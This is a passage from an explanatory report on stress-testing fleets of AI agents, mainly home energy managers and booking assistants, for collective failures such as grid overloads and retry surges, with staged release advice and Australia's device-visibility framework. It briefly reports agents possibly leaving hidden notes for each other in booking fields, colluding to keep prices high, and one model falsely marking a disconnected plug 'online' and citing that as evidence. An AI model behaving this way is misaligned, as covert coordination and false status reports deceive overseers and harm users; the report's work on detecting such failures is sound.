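If each agent finds the cheapest schedule for its own home, together they could overload the street's transformer, and a program that checked each home separately would approve every schedule. On the day that El Makroum and colleagues tested, the cheapest schedule ran all three appliances together for an hour and a half, drawing 11.2 kW. If 16 houses with those appliances shared a 50 kW transformer and all followed that schedule, they would draw 179 kW. A 9 kW limit on each house would prevent the other two appliances from running while the car charged,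 but 16 cars charging at 7.4 kW would still draw 118 kW.

Outage warnings could cause a similar surge. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, tested nine models in simulated power cuts, again in one home. One of the best, Qwen3.8-27B, repaired 94% of the faults after the power returned. Before the cut, agents scored points for the charge they added to the car, so a top score meant charging at full power. A public warning reaches every home, so a fleet of top-scoring agents would all charge just as the grid came under strain. When the researchers used software to improve the agents' instructions, Gemma 4 31B, given four hours' warning, added 41% of the battery's charge instead of 20%. Across a fleet, the new wording would roughly double the energy drawn before the outage.

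No published study appears to have put many language-model managers on one electrical transformer or let their choices affect the price. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Four copies of a model each ran a home that could store energy, cut its demand or draw on a shared reserve. They could not communicate, and each had instructions to keep its own electricity service going. The reserve refilled fastest when it was partly full.

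GPT, Gemini and Grok agents all preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its fastest refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, they drew the reserve down within five to seven rounds to a level where it refilled more slowly, and they later had less power. A calculation showed that they could have sustained the reserve by cutting demand and sharing differently. This is good evidence that a fleet can pass a test when supplies are ample and fail soon after they become scarce. It is weaker evidence about real grids, because the test included only four homes and its refilling rule comes from models of fisheries.

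Researchers could build a better test from the simulator in *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* (2026), which has 486 homes on a typical North American suburban feeder, each with a conventional energy manager. They could replace some of those managers with language models. Another option is to give the language model a smaller role. In *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026), a language model only sets the limits of a local electricity market. Other software trades within those limits, and a separate layer enforces the grid's physical limits.

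### The population test

A population test needs a simulated resource with a realistic capacity, and a price, queue or report that changes with the agents' behaviour. If a virtual power plant will sit between the homes and the grid, as in the smart grid that *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes, the simulation should also include the plant's software.

The tester changes one thing at a time. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) did this with seven very small models, separately varying the mix of models, their learning, the formation of groups and the capacity they shared. For a fleet about to be released, a practical order is:

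| Step | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise the number of agents | Peak over average load, and loop gain | The ratio rises, or the gain approaches 1 at the planned size |
| 2. Vary the share built on one model | Results for each group of users, and the profit index if agents set prices | One group does much worse while the overall average barely changes |
| 3. Give every agent the same signal | Peak over average load | The peak is much higher than with varied signals |
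| 4. Delay the feedback | Loop gain, and how long swings last | Swings that used to die out continue |
| 5. Forbid communication, then allow it | The profit index for sellers, and failed requests for buyers | Prices rise when agents can talk |

The worst outcomes need recording at every step, as well as the averages.

A tester can use a small fleet to estimate the loop gain of a larger one. Loop gain is the size of the opposite change in demand that follows an initial change, divided by the size of that initial change. Suppose every 100 extra requests a minute add one second to a service's reported wait, and each extra second makes 40 of 1,000 agents take their request elsewhere. The loop gain is 40/100, or 0.4. With 2,500 agents and the same service, 100 would leave for each extra second, and the gain would be 1. This estimate assumes that agents in a larger fleet react as strongly as before,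 so the tester should confirm it with a few large runs.

Large runs can be expensive. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, reduced the cost by asking each model to write its strategy once, as a short program. They could then simulate groups of up to 256, and a developer could read the programs before release. In one simulation, where users copied the settings of more successful users, groups of four sharing a renewable resource scored 91% on a scale from the worst possible total to the best, while groups of 64 scored 15%. The method leaves out agents that rethink their strategy as they go.

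A test can vary the **share of the population built on one model**, with other models, simple rules or people making up the rest. Ezaki and colleagues varied this share in their traffic game, where 20 players chose between two roads. When five of the players were agents, agents and people both averaged 61 minutes. When ten were agents, the overall average was almost the same, at 62 minutes, but agents averaged 67 and people 57.

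Testing how agents respond to **the same signal** requires several wordings of it and a run with no signal. In the traffic game, 50 agents with no shared report averaged 96 minutes, about as bad as those that received the warning. They remembered their own slow trips, and nearly all changed roads every morning. Tests of home energy agents also need days with many equally cheap hours, to show how the agents choose among them. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) lists a study of American feeders in which cars that started charging immediately raised the residential peak by 20%, while randomized starts lowered it by 5%.

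For electricity, the tester can also compare the simulated diversity factor with the typical range, which *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) gives as 1.4 to 3.0 for residential feeders. If the simulated factor falls towards 1, the homes are reaching peak demand at the same time.

**Delayed feedback.** A fleet that is stable with current information can become unstable when that information is delayed. Under the rules for price-following controllers, a fleet with a loop gain of 2.5 settles if a random half of its agents adjust in each round, but its swings grow if those agents act on information that is one round old.

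Agents also need to know that a report may be out of date. When the status report in the server experiment was two rounds old, GPT-6 Luna agents missed 61% of their deadlines. That rate fell to 7% with 69 added words about how the failed server could recover, but only to 52% with a reminder of the existing rules.

**Communication.** Agents without a message channel may still be able to leave each other notes in product descriptions or booking requests, so the tester should search those fields. If agents set prices, the tester should also compare the profit index (0 for competition, 1 for monopoly) with and without messages. Forcing an agent to cut its price then helps show whether retaliation is keeping prices high.

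The number of runs matters more than the number of agents in each run when looking for rare failures, because one run with 10,000 agents is only one observation of the group. If a serious failure happens in 1% of runs, 20 runs have an 82% chance of missing it, and it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With 10,000 agents and 100 rounds in each run, those 300 runs would require 300 million decisions. Testers can use less computing by searching for failures with estimated response rates or written strategies, then repeating the worst cases with real agents.

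### Ten thousand booking assistants

Suppose 10,000 assistants want to book something through a service that can handle 500 requests a second. Bookings open at noon, and all the requests arrive within two seconds, at 5,000 a second. The service handles 1,000 and rejects 9,000.

If every rejected assistant tries again exactly 30 seconds later, 9,000 requests arrive within two seconds, and the service again handles only 1,000. The last group gets through about four and a half minutes after noon, and the service is idle for 28 of every 30 seconds until then.

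If each assistant instead waits a random time of up to 60 seconds before its first request, about 167 requests arrive each second, a third of what the service can handle. Every request is served within about a minute. A window of 25 seconds would also work, with an average of 400 requests a second and a standard deviation of about 20. A window of 20 seconds would be too short, because the average would equal the capacity and roughly half the seconds would exceed it. Random retry times help even after an initial overload, since 9,000 retries spread over a minute arrive at 150 a second. Ordinary code should generate the random times, because copies of a language model asked to pick a number may pick the same one.

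Spreading the requests can't create more places. If the service has 2,000 tables, 8,000 users will go without one, however smoothly the requests arrive.

Scarcity also gives assistants a reason to ignore the delay. If tables are first come, first served, they run out after about 12 seconds. An assistant that waits a random time has a 20% chance of getting a table, while one that asks immediately is almost certain to get one. If every developer removes the delay for that reason, the surge returns.

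The service can remove this advantage by collecting requests for a minute and then drawing lots, which gives every user a 20% chance regardless of when their request arrived. It must also count only one entry per user. If each assistant sent five requests, the service would receive 833 a second even if they were spread evenly over the minute. After the draw, the service must clearly tell the 8,000 unsuccessful assistants to stop, because if each retried every ten seconds, they would add 800 requests a second for tables that are no longer available.

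Asking users for a second choice can help if tables are free at other times. With 3,000 such tables, the number of users left without a table could fall from 8,000 to 5,000. The tester should report overload and unmet demand separately, because a change that eliminates overload may not reduce unmet demand.

### Release in stages

After the simulation, a developer can release the agent to a small, randomly chosen share of users and increase the share in steps. Random selection matters because volunteers may use the agent differently from everyone else.

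Comparing users with and without the agent in the same market can mislead, because the two groups affect each other. In the traffic game with 15 agents and five people, the agents' trips took about 37 minutes longer than the people's. But the average trip for the whole group was only nine minutes longer than in all-human groups. Much of the 37-minute gap came from people saving time at the agents' expense.

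A better trial randomizes whole markets. With 40 similar towns, the developer could release the agent to no users in ten towns, 10% in another ten, 50% in ten more and everyone in the last ten. Comparing the towns would show how the peak load and the worst outcomes change with the share of users who have the agent. Each stage should last long enough to include a busy event, such as a ticket sale or a very hot evening. A good result when 25% of users have the agent doesn't guarantee one at 75%, as the traffic game also showed.

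Updates, including changes to the agents' instructions, need the same care as the first release. One way to limit how many homes update at once is to work from what the infrastructure can handle. If an update could make each home battery draw an extra 5 kW, and the grid operator can handle an unexpected 50 MW, no more than 10,000 homes should switch at the same moment. Returning to the old version is also a change, so it should be gradual too, unless the new version is causing immediate harm.

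Agents' behaviour can shift even without an announced update. Ezaki and colleagues repeated one condition with identical prompts on different dates, and the share of Luna agents that chose the recovered server without seeing the success record ranged from 27% to 52%. The developer should therefore rerun a short version of the population test regularly.

Agents need a safe state to return to when they are paused. A booking assistant can finish its current transaction and start no new ones. A home manager can't just stop running the heating, but it could fall back on an ordinary thermostat schedule. When the pause ends, the agents should restart at random times, or they will all send their waiting requests together. The owner of the shared service also needs a way to slow or refuse requests, because the owner may see the overload before any one developer does.

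Developers and service owners should agree beforehand on what triggers a pause and what they will record. Useful records of an incident include the time, the model and instruction versions, the signal the agents received, and how many agents acted. By sharing these records, companies can find a common cause even when each sees only part of the surge.

The records can't consist only of what agents report. In the outage tests, GPT-5-mini sent a message marking a disconnected television plug as "online", then used that status as evidence that the plug was working. A separate meter or server log would have exposed the error.

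### What the Australian market operator wants to see

Australia is working out how much a grid operator needs to know about devices it doesn't control. In June 2026 the head of AEMO, the national market operator, said the market can't accurately anticipate supply and demand when devices are invisible. But he said having every device report would be "overwhelming and unnecessary". The operator needs enough information to forecast accurately, and feedback on how the devices behave.

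A sample could provide much of this. At an assumed 5 kW each, Australia's 600,000 or so home batteries could together draw 3 GW. Readings from 1,000 randomly chosen homes would usually give the share of batteries charging to within three percentage points, or about 90 MW. With 10,000 homes, the margin would be about 30 MW. This works even if the batteries act together, as long as the sample is random. Finding an overloaded street would still require local measurements.

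According to AEMO's *Market Visibility Framework consultation*, all the energy ministers except Queensland's agreed in principle in December 2025 to a mandatory framework. It would cover information about price-responsive resources and, where appropriate, their scheduling by the market operator. AEMO has to recommend a detailed design by December 2026. In May it set up an advisory group to help design and test its approach, as described in AEMO's *MVF Stakeholder Advisory Group*.

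Some monitoring has already begun. A 2024 rule requires AEMO to report how unscheduled price-responsive resources affect its forecasts, and AEMO has finished consulting on how to do this (*Price Responsive Reporting Guidelines Consultation*, 2025). The rule also created a voluntary way for these resources to take part directly in the market's scheduling, but AEMO (2026) has asked to postpone that part by up to two and a half years.

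A similar arrangement for AI agents could exempt small developers and require large ones to report totals, such as the number of agents active on each model version, and the date of the next update. A random sample of detailed logs could show how agents respond to a price or a warning. None of this would require publishing any individual user's bookings.

The Australian framework takes a sensible approach, but it is still being designed, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. AEMO runs the market that contains the devices it wants to see. Restaurant bookings and computing services usually have no such central operator, so the service owners might have to make reporting a condition of access.
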